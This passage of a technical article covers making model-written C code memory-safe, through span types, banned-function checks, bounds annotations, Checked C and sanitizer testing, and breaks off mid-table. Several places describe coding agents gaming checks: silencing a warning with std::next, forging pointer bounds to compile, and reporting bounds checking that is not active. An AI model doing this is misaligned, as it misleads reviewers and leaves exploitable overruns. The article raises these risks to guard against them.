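MUST_USE bool read_name(buf *out, span packet)
{
    uint8_t n;
    span name;
    if (!span_get(packet, 0, &n)) return false;
    if (!span_sub(packet, 1, n, &name)) return false;
    return buf_set_string(out, name);
}
```

The 4-byte packet that begins with 200 now gets as far as `span_sub`, which finds 3 bytes after the first and returns false. The program copies nothing. These are the results for a 16-byte buffer:

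| Packet length | `n` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | `span_get` fails, since there is no first byte |
| 4 | 3 | copies three letters and a zero |
| 4 | 15 | `span_sub` fails, 15 > 3 |
| 17 | 16 | `buf_set_string` fails, 16 ≥ 16 |
| 4 | 200 | `span_sub` fails, 200 > 3 |

The function contains no pointer arithmetic and no bounds comparison, so a model has much less to get wrong. It could still write `span_sub(packet, 0, n, &name)`, which would make the name start with the length byte and lose its last letter. But the read would stay inside the packet, and the first ordinary test with a real name would expose the bug.

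### Returning an error, truncating or aborting

Returning an error suits the name reader, because a network program should be written to reject bad packets and keep running. The drawback is that nearly every call needs an `if` around it.

Truncation avoids the `if` but changes the data, so two people whose names share their first 15 letters would end up with the same name. Stenberg (2025) explains in *no strcpy either* how curl, a widely used data transfer tool and library, removed `strncpy`. The project made each copy either complete or fail, because a partial copy is rarely the right choice.

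Aborting is convenient where only a mistake in the program could cause the failure:

```c
uint8_t span_at(span s, size_t i)
{
    if (i >= s.len_) abort();
    return s.ptr_[i];
}
```

A loop can use `span_at(s, i)` directly in an expression. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, has a C++ span type, `base::span`, and Chromium's *Security for Agents* says that release builds also detect an out-of-bounds index into it. A crash is much better than an overrun, but an attacker who can trigger a crash with a hostile packet can shut down the service. Stenberg's *Writing C for curl*, however, says that a system library cannot exit or abort on errors and must let the application decide what to do.

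For string copies, curl uses `curlx_strcopy`, which takes the destination, the destination's size, the source and the source's length, and copies only if the string and its terminating zero fit. If they don't fit, a debug build stops, while a release build leaves an empty string in the destination without returning an error. Readers of Stenberg's post objected that a caller can't tell this failure from an empty source. Stenberg replied that curl calls the function only where the copy is certain to fit, so a failure means that someone made a mistake when editing the code.

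That rule is defensible for a project with careful reviewers, but model-written callers can't be trusted to ensure that the copy fits, so a result that the compiler forces the caller to check is a better default. Stenberg's reason for the new function also applies to these callers. Over decades of edits by different people, a size check can end up far from the `strcpy` it protects, and a later change between them can make the check useless. An agent editing a long function can separate them in an afternoon.

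### Hiding the inner pointer

C can hide the fields completely. If the header contains only `typedef struct buf buf;` and `buffer.c` holds the definition, then `b->ptr_` does not compile in any other file. Other files also cannot declare a `buf` as a local variable, because the structure's size is not visible there. Each `buf` therefore usually comes from `malloc` and needs a `free`, which creates new chances for lifetime errors. For small, short-lived buffers, visible fields with a rule against accessing them directly are probably better.

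*C++ Safe Buffers*, a guide from the developers of the Clang compiler, calls such types "very unergonomic" in plain C. The developers also expect weaker guarantees there, because C encapsulates data poorly, and prefer an extension that makes the compiler check bounds. The extension works only in compilers that support it, while the types above work with any compiler once `MUST_USE` is suitably defined.

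Some code has to have the raw pointer, because operating-system calls take one. That code can live in `buffer.c` as well:

```c
MUST_USE bool buf_recv(buf *b, int fd)
{
    ssize_t got = recv(fd, b->ptr_, b->cap_, 0);
    if (got < 0) return false;
    b->len_ = (size_t)got;
    return true;
}

span buf_view(const buf *b) { return (span){ b->ptr_, b->len_ }; }
```

`recv` reads from a network connection and returns the number of bytes that arrived. The rest of the program calls `buf_view` to get a span of exactly those bytes and never handles the buffer's address.

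### A project library or an existing one

The module so far is well under a hundred lines. It fits in a prompt, a reviewer can read all of it, and a project can add operations as its parsers need them. However, a project may end up with several such modules. According to Stenberg, curl once had too many separate implementations of growing buffers, and its developers had made several mistakes in them. They replaced these with a single set of helper functions, which now serves about 80 buffers, each with its own maximum size. The maximum adds a simple check, since a host name buffer that reaches a megabyte is evidence of a bug or an attack.

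Microsoft's lib0xc, released in 2026 under the permissive MIT license, is a ready-made alternative for C. It uses C11 and extensions of GCC and Clang, and it runs on Linux and macOS. Its function `ssprintf` takes the same arguments as `sprintf`, the standard function that prints text into a buffer without a limit, so a developer can search an old project for one and substitute the other. `ssprintf` accepts only a destination whose size the compiler can see:

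```c
char name[16];
ssprintf(name, "%s", s);      /* compiles, limited to 16 bytes */

void f(char *out, const char *s)
{
    ssprintf(out, "%s", s);   /* compiler error: size unknown */
}
```

The fix given in the error message is to pass the size into the function and call `snprintf`, which rules out the earlier `sizeof out` mistake. Another macro, `__cast_signed_unsigned`, converts a signed integer to an unsigned one and stops the program if the value is negative. The library also offers a buffer object and a way to free a heap allocation automatically when its variable goes out of scope. The library works with Clang's bounds-checking extension in projects that enable it.

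As of May 2026, no production system used lib0xc. Its author was about to leave Microsoft and hoped to continue the work at a new employer. A team that adopts it should be ready to maintain its own copy.

Depending on a library can cause problems even when the library is good. Chromium's developers converted part of its testing code to `base::span` with a script and refined the result with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. They later reverted the change because other projects reuse that code and can't use Chromium's base library. A small module that projects can copy into their own code avoids this problem. Either way, the prompt should probably include the header, since a model will rarely have seen a new library in training and will never have seen a private one.

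### Rules that a program can check

Types help only if the model uses them. A project can write its restrictions down as a safer subset of C, in a standing instruction file:

```text
Outside src/buffer.c:
- Pass memory as span or buf, never as a raw pointer.
- Do not call memcpy, memmove, strcpy, strncpy, strcat,
  sprintf, gets or scanf.
- Do not use fields whose names end in an underscore.
- If buffer.h lacks an operation you need, stop and report it.
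The change must pass tools/check-buffers.sh and build without warnings.
```

The fourth rule matters because a model that lacks an operation will otherwise tend to improvise one with a raw pointer. The script can be this short:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
bad='memcpy|memmove|strcpy|strncpy|strcat|sprintf|gets|scanf|ptr_|len_|cap_'
if git grep --untracked -nwE "$bad" -- '*.c' '*.h' ':!src/buffer.*'
then
    echo 'Use the functions in src/buffer.h instead.' >&2
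    exit 1
fi
```

The search prints each offending line with its file name and line number, so an agent can act on it. The `--untracked` option includes files that the agent has created but not yet added to the repository. The search also matches comments, so a remark about `gets` fails the check, which is a small annoyance.

curl has worked this way for a long time. Stenberg (2013), in *banning "unsafe" functions*, added a search for `sprintf`, `strcat` and `gets` to the project's style checker after a security vulnerability. Today a proposed change that uses a banned function fails the automatic tests. The project also treats every compiler warning as an error, in more than 220 test configurations.

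The compiler can enforce a ban too. Debian's copy of *banned.h*, a header file from the version-control program Git, redefines each banned function as a macro. Applied to `memcpy`, the method looks like this:

```c
#define BANNED(func) sorry_##func##_is_a_banned_function
#undef memcpy
#define memcpy(d, s, n) BANNED(memcpy)
```

A macro can ban `memcpy` by making the preprocessor replace every call to it with the name `sorry_memcpy_is_a_banned_function`. No variable with that name exists, so the build stops with an error that includes the explanation. The Git change that introduced this method, *automatically ban strcpy()*, aimed for a readable error that works with any compiler and gives the line of the original call, which helps an agent as well as a person.

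Ordinary warnings catch some of the mistakes that a ban misses. OpenSSF's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2026) recommends `-Wall` and `-Wconversion`, among others, for all C code. `-Wconversion` warns when a number is implicitly converted to a smaller type that may not hold it. This matters for spans because a length computed in 64 bits can wrap when the program stores it in a 32-bit variable. `span_sub` then checks the wrapped value correctly and accepts a request for the wrong length. With `-Werror`, the warning stops the build.

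Banning functions such as `memcpy` doesn't prevent hand-written copies. A model that can't call `memcpy` may write `for (i = 0; i < n; i++) out[i] = packet[i + 1];`, which has the same overrun but contains no banned word. A text search can't reliably identify unsafe uses of `out[i]`, because a safe access to a fixed array looks the same. Clang's `-Wunsafe-buffer-usage` flags indexing and arithmetic on raw pointers, but its guide describes it as a tool for hardening C++.

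Chromium uses such a subset in a very large C++ project. Its *The Unsafe Buffers Clang plugin* describes a compiler add-on that turns unsafe buffer operations, including `memcpy` calls, into errors. Developers can exempt a directory, a file or a single expression. A permanent exemption for an expression needs a comment beginning `SAFETY:` that explains why the expression is safe for all possible input, and reviewers should reject exemptions that lack this comment. Another marker, `UNSAFE_TODO`, covers code not yet converted. When developers turn on the check for a directory, often 85 percent or more of its files already comply, so a project can adopt the rules gradually without rewriting everything.

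A programmer can also silence the warning without making the code safer. In C++, replacing `pointer + index` with `std::next(pointer, index)` moves the same unchecked arithmetic into a system header, where the plugin doesn't report it. An agent whose goal is a clean build has a strong incentive to use this workaround, so Chromium's guide explicitly forbids it.

### Wrong lengths, old callers and dangling spans

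The checks compare each request with the stored length, and they are worthless if that length is wrong. Clang's guide calls the place where a program allocates a buffer the only reliable source of its size. It gives the example of a function that receives a source and a target, each with its size, and builds a span from the target's pointer and the source's size. All later checks then use the wrong number. For local buffers, a macro can create the memory and the structure from the same value:

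```c
#define BUF(name, n) \
    uint8_t name##_mem[n]; \
    buf name = { name##_mem, 0, (n) }

BUF(name, 16);
if (!read_name(&name, packet)) return false;
```

A subtler mistake is to set a span's length to the size of the array instead of the amount of data received. Suppose a program receives packets into a 1,500-byte array and builds its span with a length of 1,500 when only 4 bytes arrived. If `n` is 12, `span_sub` succeeds because the span has 1,499 bytes after the first. The name then consists of three letters from the packet and nine bytes left over from an earlier one, perhaps from another user. No bounds check at any level detects this, because every access stays inside the array. `buf_recv` prevents the mistake by recording the length that `recv` returned. The search script would miss it because `span s = { mem, 1500 }` fills the fields without naming them, so a reviewer has to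 look for such lines.

Chromium's reviewers check the safety comments that accompany such code. Angulo (2026), in *spanification*, proposed an automatic conversion of some tracing code that built a span from a raw pointer. The `SAFETY:` comment argued that the data could never exceed 256 mebibytes. A reviewer, Stephen Nusko, answered that this did not explain why the code was safe, and Angulo changed the marker back to `UNSAFE_TODO`. The comment gave a limit on the data's size but did not establish that the pointer and length belonged together. Safety comments written by models deserve the same scrutiny.

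Code can also take the raw pointer back out of a span, as in `memcpy(dst, s.ptr_, 16)`, which copies 16 bytes without checking the span's length. This happens mostly where code calls older functions that accept only raw pointers. Clang's advice is to write the real function with spans and give old callers a thin unsafe wrapper that builds the span. If the span version instead unpacks its argument and calls the old code, the program has the correct length but doesn't check accesses against it.

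Existing callers still have to supply the correct length. *Yes we can secure C*, in the newsletter cybersect, discusses a Linux driver function that decodes text into a buffer without knowing the buffer's size. It recommends adding the destination's capacity to the function's parameters and checking it next to each write, rather than checking the size before the call, as someone had proposed. It suggests asking a model to make the change and list every caller, with either the right size to pass or a note that the caller doesn't know it. By its rough estimate, about 10 percent of callers don't know the size and need a larger redesign. The list is useful even where the model can't finish the change, because it shows where the program doesn't track a buffer's size.

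Spans do nothing about lifetime errors. This function compiles and passes every length check:

```c
bool current_name(span packet, span *out)
{
    BUF(name, 16);
    if (!read_name(&name, packet)) return false;
    *out = buf_view(&name);    /* wrong: name's memory ends here */
    return true;
}
```

The caller receives a dangling span, which has the right length but points to stack memory that other functions will soon reuse. Spans may make this mistake easier, since they are quick to copy and store, and the structure doesn't record who owns the memory. A workable rule for generated code is that a function may receive spans but not store them, and may return a span only if it is part of one it received. In this example the caller should pass in a `buf`.

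### Experience with models

Nobody seems to have measured whether a language model makes fewer bounds errors when the prompt gives it span types for C. The argument for these types is that a correct `span_sub` cannot return a view that extends past the span it was given, whether a person or a model wrote the call.

The closest practical experience comes from Chromium's C++ code, where the project runs Gemini CLI on one source file at a time to replace unsafe buffer operations with spans. Chromium's description of the project gives no success rate. The prompt, *spanify-buffers*, instructs the model to avoid raw pointer arithmetic, check the result of every read that can fail, and trace each pointer back to its origin instead of wrapping it in a span where it appears. It also forbids two unsafe constructions that the compiler does not yet flag, so avoiding those depends on the model following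 the prompt.

One of the prompt's example solutions would not compile, because it calls `copy_from` on a `std::array`, which has no such function. An agent that builds its code would notice this error. Building would not catch a conversion with an offset wrong by one, though, and the prompt requires a test run only if the model edited a test file.

*Raw Pointer Rewriting with LLMs for Translating C to Safer Rust* (2025) reports the closest experiment to a direct test of this practice. After C code is automatically translated to Rust, its system uses a model to replace raw pointers with safer structures such as slices, which keep a pointer and its length together. It removed many raw pointers but not all of them. This suggests models can work out which pointer goes with which length in existing code, though Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes that a C compiler accepts.

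A direct test would take little work. Researchers could give one model the same message-parsing tasks twice, once with ordinary C and once with `buffer.h` and the search script, then run both sets of programs on hostile packets. They would also need to count the programs that work, because a model that uses an unfamiliar header badly might produce safe parsers that reject valid names.

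## Bounds checked by the compiler

A span protects only the code that uses it, and a single hand-written loop over a raw pointer avoids all its checks. A compiler can cover that loop too. If the source code gives each pointer's length, the compiler can insert a check before every access and reject code that leaves a length out. A note in the source that gives a length is called a bounds annotation. The system in widest production use is probably `-fbounds-safety`, an extension to C that Apple wrote for the Clang compiler. With it, the array-filling function from the first section begins like this:

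```c
void fill(int *__counted_by(count) buf, size_t count);
```

The annotation declares `count` as the length of `buf`, so the faulty loop, which runs while `i <= count`, stops before it writes the eleventh integer. The program executes a trap, an instruction that halts it on purpose.

This changes what a language model has to get right. It states each length once, and the compiler writes the comparisons.

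### The annotations and their defaults

| Annotation | What the pointer may reach |
|---|---|
| `__counted_by(n)` | `n` elements |
| `__sized_by(n)` | `n` bytes, for `void *` pointers, whose elements have no size |
| `__ended_by(end)` | everything up to, but not including, the address `end` |
| `__null_terminated` | a run of values that ends with a zero |
| `__single` | one object |
| `__unsafe_indexable` | anything, without checks, as in ordinary C |

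The length can be a constant, another parameter or field, or arithmetic such as `a * b`. The variants `__counted_by_or_null` and `__sized_by_or_null` suit functions like `malloc`, which may return a null pointer when the caller requests 100 bytes.

Few pointers need an annotation because the defaults suit most of them. By default, a pointer in a parameter, structure field or global variable is `__single`, and the compiler rejects any arithmetic on it. Most such pointers do point to one object, so they compile unchanged. A `const char *` is instead treated as a zero-terminated string, which a program can step through one character at a time but cannot index.

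Clang automatically turns each local pointer variable into a wide pointer, which holds the current address and the upper and lower limits of the memory it may reach. A wide pointer takes 24 bytes instead of 8 on a 64-bit machine. Parameters can't change size like this, because a function compiled with the extension could then no longer exchange pointers with code compiled without it. Na calls the combination of annotations at function boundaries and wide pointers inside functions the extension's most important contribution.

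The defaults also fix two problems from earlier sections. Standard C ignores the 16 in a parameter declared as `char buf[16]`, but the defaults make the parameter a pointer with `__counted_by(16)`. A local pointer takes its limits from the size the program actually passed to `malloc`. In the 32-bit example where `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` wraps around and reserves 4 bytes, the pointer's upper limit is also 4 bytes, so writing `a[1]` traps instead of overrunning the buffer.

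### The name reader, annotated

The original name reader does not compile with `-fbounds-safety`. Both parameters count as `__single`, so `packet + 1` and `out[n]` are errors. Clang's message for an index like `n` is that it "must use a constant index of 0 to be in bounds", according to LLVM's *Adoption Guide for -fbounds-safety*, from the open-source project that develops Clang. Standard C accepts the same line without complaint. To satisfy the compiler, somebody has to supply the two missing lengths:

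```c
#include <ptrcheck.h>
#include <string.h>

void read_name(char *__counted_by(cap) out, size_t cap,
               const unsigned char *__counted_by(len) packet, size_t len)
{
    size_t n = packet[0];
    memcpy(out, packet + 1, n);
    out[n] = '\0';
}
```

The function body is the unsafe one from the first section and contains no comparison. Suppose a caller, also compiled with the extension, passes a 16-byte array `name` with `cap` set to 16, and the 4-byte packet beginning with 200, with `len` set to 4.

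At the call, code inserted by the compiler confirms that `name` has at least 16 elements and that the packet's array has at least 4. Inside the function, reading `packet[0]` is fine because 0 is less than 4, and `n` becomes 200. The expression `packet + 1` is a wide pointer with 3 bytes left before its upper limit. Clang treats `memcpy` as if its declaration had `__sized_by(n)` on both pointers, so before the copy the program compares 200 with the 16 bytes available at `out` and the 3 at `packet + 1`. Because 200 exceeds both, the program traps before copying anything.

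| Packet length | `n` | Where the program stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | at `packet[0]`, since 0 is not less than 0 |
| 4 | 3 | nowhere; it copies three letters and a zero |
| 4 | 15 | before `memcpy`, with 3 bytes to read |
| 17 | 16 | at `out[16]`, after copying 16 letters |
| 4 | 200 | before `memcpy`, with 3 bytes to read and 16 to write |

Trapping is a poor way to reject a packet, though, because anyone who can send four bytes can then stop the service, as with the aborting `span_at` function earlier. The function should therefore keep its hand-written conditions, return -1 for bad packets, and leave the trap for mistakes in those conditions. Keeping both sets of checks adds less run-time overhead than it seems. LLVM's *Implementation plans for -fbounds-safety* describe how the optimizer uses the program's own comparisons to delete inserted checks that they make unnecessary. In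 a loop that runs while `i < count`, the optimizer can remove the check on `p[i]` completely.

Inside an operating-system kernel, a trap crashes the whole machine. XNU's *bound checks*, a guide for developers of Apple's kernel, calls this better than a compromised system but "still a drastic measure". The kernel's build system has several settings for how strictly each file enforces its checks.

### Updating a pointer and its count together

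An annotation would be useless if the program could change the count afterwards. In `read_name`, adding 1,000 to `len` would make every later check pass. The extension therefore requires a program that changes a pointer or its count to assign both, side by side, with nothing between them that has other effects. A parser that moves past a two-byte field looks like this:

```c
packet += 2;      /* alone: compile error */

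packet += 2;      /* together: accepted, with a check */
len -= 2;
```

The inserted code computes both new values before storing either. It checks that the new pointer lies within the old limits and that the new count fits in the remaining memory. If `len` is 1, `packet + 2` is past the end and the program traps. In standard C, `len - 2` would wrap to a very large number, and every later check against `len` would pass.

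Programmers can avoid this problem by copying the parameters into local variables. Olsson and Stefanski (2025), in *Adopting -fbounds-safety in practice*, show a loop that decrements a count while incrementing a pointer. The compiler rejects the loop when it changes the parameters directly but accepts it when it changes local copies. The local pointer is a wide pointer, which stores its own bounds, so it doesn't need the count. Accesses are still checked, so this is the fix to suggest to a model whose loop relies on `*buf++`.

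When a pointer is a field of a structure, its count has to be a field of the same structure. The discussion under the *RFC* explains this restriction using the example of a count kept in a nested structure. Other code could hold a pointer to only the inner structure and increase the count there, and the compiler could not detect that this affects the outer structure's pointer.

### Reported cost

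Olsson and Stefanski report measurements that Apple made in 2023 on Ptrdist and Olden, two sets of benchmark programs that use pointers heavily.

| Measurement | Average | Range across programs |
|---|---|---|
| Run time | +5.1% | -1% to +29% |
| Code size | +9.1% | -1.4% to +38% |

Encoding and decoding audio took about 1 percent longer. Apple's March 2026 talk *Eliminate bounds safety vulnerabilities in C and C++* reports later tests of the networking code in its kernel. The slowdown was within measurement noise in 93 percent of those tests and below 2 percent in the rest. All these numbers come from Apple, which designed the extension. The averages are believable because well-written C already contains many of the comparisons, but a project with one hot loop over pointers should consider the 29 percent figure and measure its own code.

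Adding the annotations also takes time, which Olsson and Stefanski estimate at about an hour for every 2,000 lines. At that rate, a project of 100,000 lines would take about 50 hours.

### Which compilers have it

Apple's own compiler supports the extension, and developers can turn it on for C files in Xcode, Apple's programming environment, with the `ENABLE_C_BOUNDS_SAFETY` setting. Apple's *Enabling enhanced security for your app* lists this setting as optional, so projects that adopt the company's general package of security settings must still enable it separately. Apple uses the extension in its kernel's networking code, its image and audio codecs, its secure-boot libraries and some firmware. In the 2026 talk, Apple described a flaw in a widely used audio library that let attackers run code on a device without any action by the user. The exploit failed on Apple's systems, which the company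 credits to bounds checking.

Mainline Clang, which most people outside Apple use, doesn't have the full `-fbounds-safety` extension. LLVM's adoption guide describes it as not yet available there and directs readers to a separate copy of the compiler's source. LLVM plans to keep the incomplete version behind an experimental option. The new options listed in LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1 and *Clang (In-Progress) Release Notes* for version 24 do not include `-fbounds-safety`. GCC is further behind. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Security features status update* (2025) marks the extension "in progress" for Clang and "needed" for GCC. Apple is working with the C standards committee to add bounds safety to the language.

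Both compilers do have a smaller feature with a confusingly similar name. The `counted_by` attribute ties a pointer stored in a structure to a count in the same structure:

```c
struct message {
    size_t len;
    unsigned char *data __attribute__((counted_by(len)));
};
```

Mainline Clang has accepted the `counted_by` attribute on pointers since version 21, according to Wendling's Linux kernel change *Compiler Attributes*. The compiler uses the count for "sanity checks" and to calculate an object's size at run time, according to LLVM's *Add support for 'counted_by' on struct pointers*. Features such as fortify source can then compare the size of a copy with the real size of `data`. But the attribute doesn't make the compiler reject pointers that lack a length, and it doesn't help with parameters like `out`.

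The names overlap enough to mislead a model, and so does a deliberate convenience. Compilers without the extension can define `__counted_by` and its relatives as nothing, so the annotated name reader builds there as plain C. An agent working on an ordinary Linux machine may add correct annotations, see the build succeed, and report that the compiler now checks the code's bounds when it checks nothing. A few lines in a shared header prevent this:

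```c
#ifndef __has_feature
#define __has_feature(x) 0
#endif
#if !__has_feature(bounds_safety)
#error "build this file with -fbounds-safety"
#endif
```

This also gives up portability, so a project that needs to build with GCC should set the rule only for its release or test build.

Ordinary compiler warnings have improved in the meantime. Clang 23.1 warns when a program dynamically allocates a buffer and then passes the pointer's `sizeof` to `snprintf` as the size limit, which is the tempting but wrong way to fix the name reader.

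### Checked C

Microsoft's Checked C tried the same idea earlier, with new types in place of annotations on old ones. Elliott, Ruef, Hicks and Tarditi described it in 2018 in *Checked C*. It has three kinds of checked pointer. A `_Ptr<T>` points to one object and allows no arithmetic. An `_Array_ptr<T>` points into an array and needs declared bounds before the program can use it to reach memory. An `_Nt_array_ptr<T>` points into an array that ends with a zero, so a program may read as far as that zero. The name reader's first line becomes:

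```c
void read_name(_Array_ptr<char> out : count(cap), size_t cap,
               _Array_ptr<const unsigned char> packet : count(len),
               size_t len);
```

The reported average slowdown was 8.6 percent on programs from Olden and Ptrdist, the suites Apple later used. Apple's extension had a lower figure, but this is not good evidence that its design is faster, because the teams measured years apart with different compilers.

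The two systems differ more in when they detect a mistake. Checked C's compiler tries to prove that the declared bounds are right and by default rejects code where it can't. The *RFC* objects that an imperfect prover then forces programmers to rewrite correct code or mark it as unchecked. Apple's extension leaves more checking to run time, so it accepts more existing C, but some wrong annotations stay hidden until a test reaches them. The *RFC* also notes that other compilers reject Checked C's syntax, while Apple's annotations can be defined as empty macros for them.

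Checked C's strictness helps a model because the compiler can report errors without test input. But the prover may also reject correct code. A model can then contort the code until the prover accepts it, and the *RFC*'s criticism suggests that this would happen often.

### Getting a model to write the annotations

Converting old code to Checked C by hand is slow, so researchers built a tool called 3C to automate it before language models were good enough to help. 3C uses static analysis to replace raw pointers with checked ones and infer array bounds. When it can't convert something, it identifies the code responsible, a programmer restructures that code, and the tool runs again.

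Static analysis struggles with lengths that follow only from the meaning of a program, such as a field called `nitems` that counts the entries of a table allocated in another file. A model can often guess such a relationship from the names. MSA, a tool that Mohammed, Lal and colleagues described in *Enabling Memory Safety of C Programs using LLMs* (2024), combined the two methods. It works roughly as follows:

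1. A lightweight static analysis determines which declarations depend on which others, and this fixes the order of the work. A structure that holds a packet would come before the functions that use it.
2. The tool takes one declaration at a time and gives it to the model with the context it needs, including annotations from earlier steps.
3. The model adds the bounds, and rewrites code that can't carry an annotation as it stands.
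4. The Checked C compiler accepts or rejects the result, so a wrong guess doesn't have to survive until the end.

MSA inferred 86 percent of the required annotations in programs of up to 20,000 lines. That figure is out of date, since the models are from 2024 or before. The procedure is still useful, because even a model that can read a whole project at once benefits when the compiler checks each small change before the next one builds on it. The missing 14 percent matters more than it would in most benchmarks, because a person still has to work out those annotations, and they are presumably the hard ones. In a program that needed 500 annotations, that would leave 70.

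*CNnotator* (2026) aims for proof instead of run-time checks by having a model write annotations for CN, a verification tool for C. A CN annotation describes the memory a function needs when it starts and the memory it hands back when it returns. For the name reader, it would require `cap` bytes at `out` and `len` bytes at `packet`. CN then tries to prove that the function stays inside that memory for all inputs that meet the requirement. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 90 percent of cases on its first attempt and 97 percent overall. o3 is a 2025 model, so a current one may well do better.

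A proof is useful only if the function's callers can meet the requirement it assumes. A model could make the original name reader easy to verify by requiring that the packet's first byte is always less than 16 and less than the packet's length. The proof would be correct, but the function would still overrun its buffers on a hostile packet that broke the requirement. Nobody would discover the problem until they tried to verify the code that receives packets from the network, which can't guarantee that every packet meets the requirement.

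C-rusted, by Bagnara, Bagnara and Serafini, mainly defends against lifetime errors, which `-fbounds-safety` does not prevent, so a project could sensibly use both. Its annotations, which borrow ideas from Rust, record which part of a program owns a resource and whether access to it is exclusive or shared. A separate static analyzer checks the annotations, and any C compiler can build the annotated program.

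None of this measures how well models write `__counted_by` annotations. The task is easier than writing CN specifications, since most functions already have the count next to the pointer, and the compiler reports each place where an annotation is missing. The LLVM guide's procedure for people also suits an agent, which can turn the extension on for one file, annotate until the file compiles, run the tests to find new traps, and move to the next file. Apple's talk recommends annotating the headers first, so that each function's callers see the same lengths.

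### What a wrong annotation does

If a model writes `n > cap` instead of `n >= cap`, the program builds, passes its tests and overruns its buffer when a packet arrives with `n` equal to `cap`. A mistake in an annotation usually causes a visible failure. The table shows what happens if the model annotates `packet` wrongly and a checked caller passes a 4-byte array containing 3, A, n, a, with `len` 4 and `cap` 16.

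| Annotation on `packet` | Result |
|---|---|
| none | compile error at `packet + 1` |
| `__counted_by(len)` | correct |
| `__counted_by(cap)` | trap at the call, since the array has 4 bytes, not 16 |
| `__counted_by(len + 1)` | trap at the call, since the array has 4 bytes, not 5 |
| `__counted_by(len - 1)` | trap before `memcpy`, which needs 3 bytes and has 2 |

A pointer's limits are set where the program creates the memory, at an array declaration or a call to `malloc`, because the compiler has the true size there. Whenever the program passes or assigns that pointer to an annotated one, the inserted check confirms that the annotated length fits within the existing limits. The length can therefore shrink between the array and the final access, but it can't grow. Every access then stays inside the original memory, whatever the model wrote, provided that each step is in checked code.

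That guarantee covers the whole array, which may be larger than the data, so leftover bytes can leak here too, as they can through a span whose length is too large. If the caller receives packets into a 1,500-byte array, `__counted_by(cap)` on `packet` passes the check at the call, because 16 is less than 1,500. A 4-byte packet that claims a 12-letter name then causes no trap. The right annotation, `__counted_by(len)`, would have stopped it, because `len` is 4. A wrong annotation in checked code can't cause an overrun, but it can still leak old data. A test for this has to check the returned name, because the program won't crash. Keeping the hand-written comparison with `len` also catches the problem.

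### Where an overrun can still happen

The argument fails wherever a step happens outside checked code. The most common case is probably an old caller in a file that hasn't adopted the extension, where nothing compares `cap` with the buffer's real size. If the caller passes a 16-byte buffer and a `cap` of 64, every check inside `read_name` uses 64. A well-formed 64-byte packet with a 63-character name passes them all, and the function writes 64 bytes, 48 of them outside the buffer.

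Mistakes also go unreported when checked code calls an unchecked library. Olsson and Stefanski recommend annotating only a library's headers as an easy way to start, and models are well suited to this repetitive work. But the compiler never compares the annotations with the library's code.

```c
/* label.c, built without the extension, always writes 16 bytes */
void get_label(char *__counted_by(8) out);      /* wrong */
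```

A caller with an 8-byte array satisfies the check, and `get_label` then writes 8 bytes past its end. An annotation that overstates the length of a buffer the library returns is equally dangerous, because the caller's later checks all use the false number. A successful build does not show that the annotations in model-written headers for unchecked libraries are correct, so a person should compare these headers line by line with the library's source or documentation.

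Checked code sometimes has to accept a raw pointer from such a library, and the extension has a function for that:

```c
unsigned char *p =
    __unsafe_forge_bidi_indexable(unsigned char *, get_buf(), 1500);
```

This makes a wide pointer with a limit of 1,500 bytes, and the compiler uses the number as given. If `get_buf` returns 512 bytes, the program can read 988 bytes too many through a pointer that looks fully checked. An agent with instructions to make a file compile has a reason to reach for this, much as one working on Chromium might reach for `std::next`. At least the extension's names make it easy to search for. The forging functions, the unchecked pointer type, the conversions for strings and the macro that makes a whole file's parameters unchecked all contain the same word:

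```sh
git grep -n 'unsafe_' -- '*.c' '*.h'
```

A reviewer should read every new line this finds, and also any change to the build files, because removing the option for one file removes all of that file's checks.

Casts are harder to search for. The extension doesn't enforce type safety, and it allows a pointer to one kind of object to become a pointer to another, as C does. Many C libraries hand a callback function a `void *` that the callback converts back to its own structure:

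```c
void on_packet(void *ctx)
{
    struct message *m = (struct message *)ctx;
    handle(m->data, m->len);
}
```

If somebody registered the callback with a different structure, `m->len` and `m->data` are unrelated bytes. Even if `data` is annotated with `__counted_by(len)`, the bounds checks then use a meaningless limit for a meaningless address, and nothing in the source marks the code as unsafe.

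The rule about updating a pointer and its count together keeps them consistent only for a single thread, as the *RFC* acknowledges, so another thread may read the new pointer with the old count. A wide pointer also keeps its limits after the program frees the memory, so bounds checks don't catch use after free. Clang 24 checks C code for some lifetime errors within a single function by default, but it only produces warnings.

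### Translating to Rust instead

Moving the code to Rust avoids most of this, because Rust's slices always carry their lengths and its compiler also prevents most lifetime errors. Apple's talk recommends a memory-safe language for new code, but estimates that a complete rewrite of existing C and C++ would take decades. Models can speed up the translation, though a mechanical translation tends to keep C's raw pointers inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where Rust does not check them. The 2025 work on raw pointers described earlier removed many of these pointers but not all. Models can still make the underlying mistake in Rust, as the many integer overflows in Nogueira and colleagues' 2026 Rust results show. Projects that mix the languages may still want annotated C headers. The *RFC* suggests that a tool could read `__counted_by` and give the Rust side a slice instead of a bare pointer.

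## Testing generated C with sanitizers and fuzzing

Most of the C that a model edits has no span types or bounds annotations, and adding them takes time. Any C program can still run under sanitizers during testing. Sanitizers report only the errors that an input triggers, so the choice of inputs matters as much as the checks.

### Building and running the tests

The following program tests the original, unsafe name reader, which takes only two pointers. The program's argument sets the length of the name. The packet always contains the number of letters given in its first byte, so any error must come from the write.

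```c
/* test_name.c */
#include <stdio.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include <string.h>

void read_name(char *out, const unsigned char *packet);

int main(int argc, char **argv)
{
    if (argc != 2) return 2;
    size_t n = strtoul(argv[1], NULL, 10);   /* 0 to 255 */
    unsigned char *packet = malloc(n + 1);
    char *name = malloc(16);
    if (packet == NULL || name == NULL) return 2;
    packet[0] = (unsigned char)n;
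    memset(packet + 1, 'a', n);
    read_name(name, packet);
    puts(name);
    free(name);
    free(packet);
    return 0;
}
```

An agent or a person can build and run it like this:

```sh
clang -std=c17 -g -O1 -fno-omit-frame-pointer \
  -fsanitize=address,undefined -fno-sanitize-recover=undefined \
  name.c test_name.c -o test_name
./test_name 10
./test_name 16
```

The option `-fsanitize=address,undefined` turns on ASan and UBSan together. `-g` and `-fno-omit-frame-pointer` make the reports easier to read, and `-O1` keeps the program reasonably fast. ASan stops the program at the first error and returns a failing exit code. UBSan by default prints a message and lets the program continue, so a script that checks only the exit code would count the test as passed. `-fno-sanitize-recover=undefined` makes UBSan stop the program too.

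| `n` | Bytes written to the 16-byte buffer | Result |
|---|---|---|
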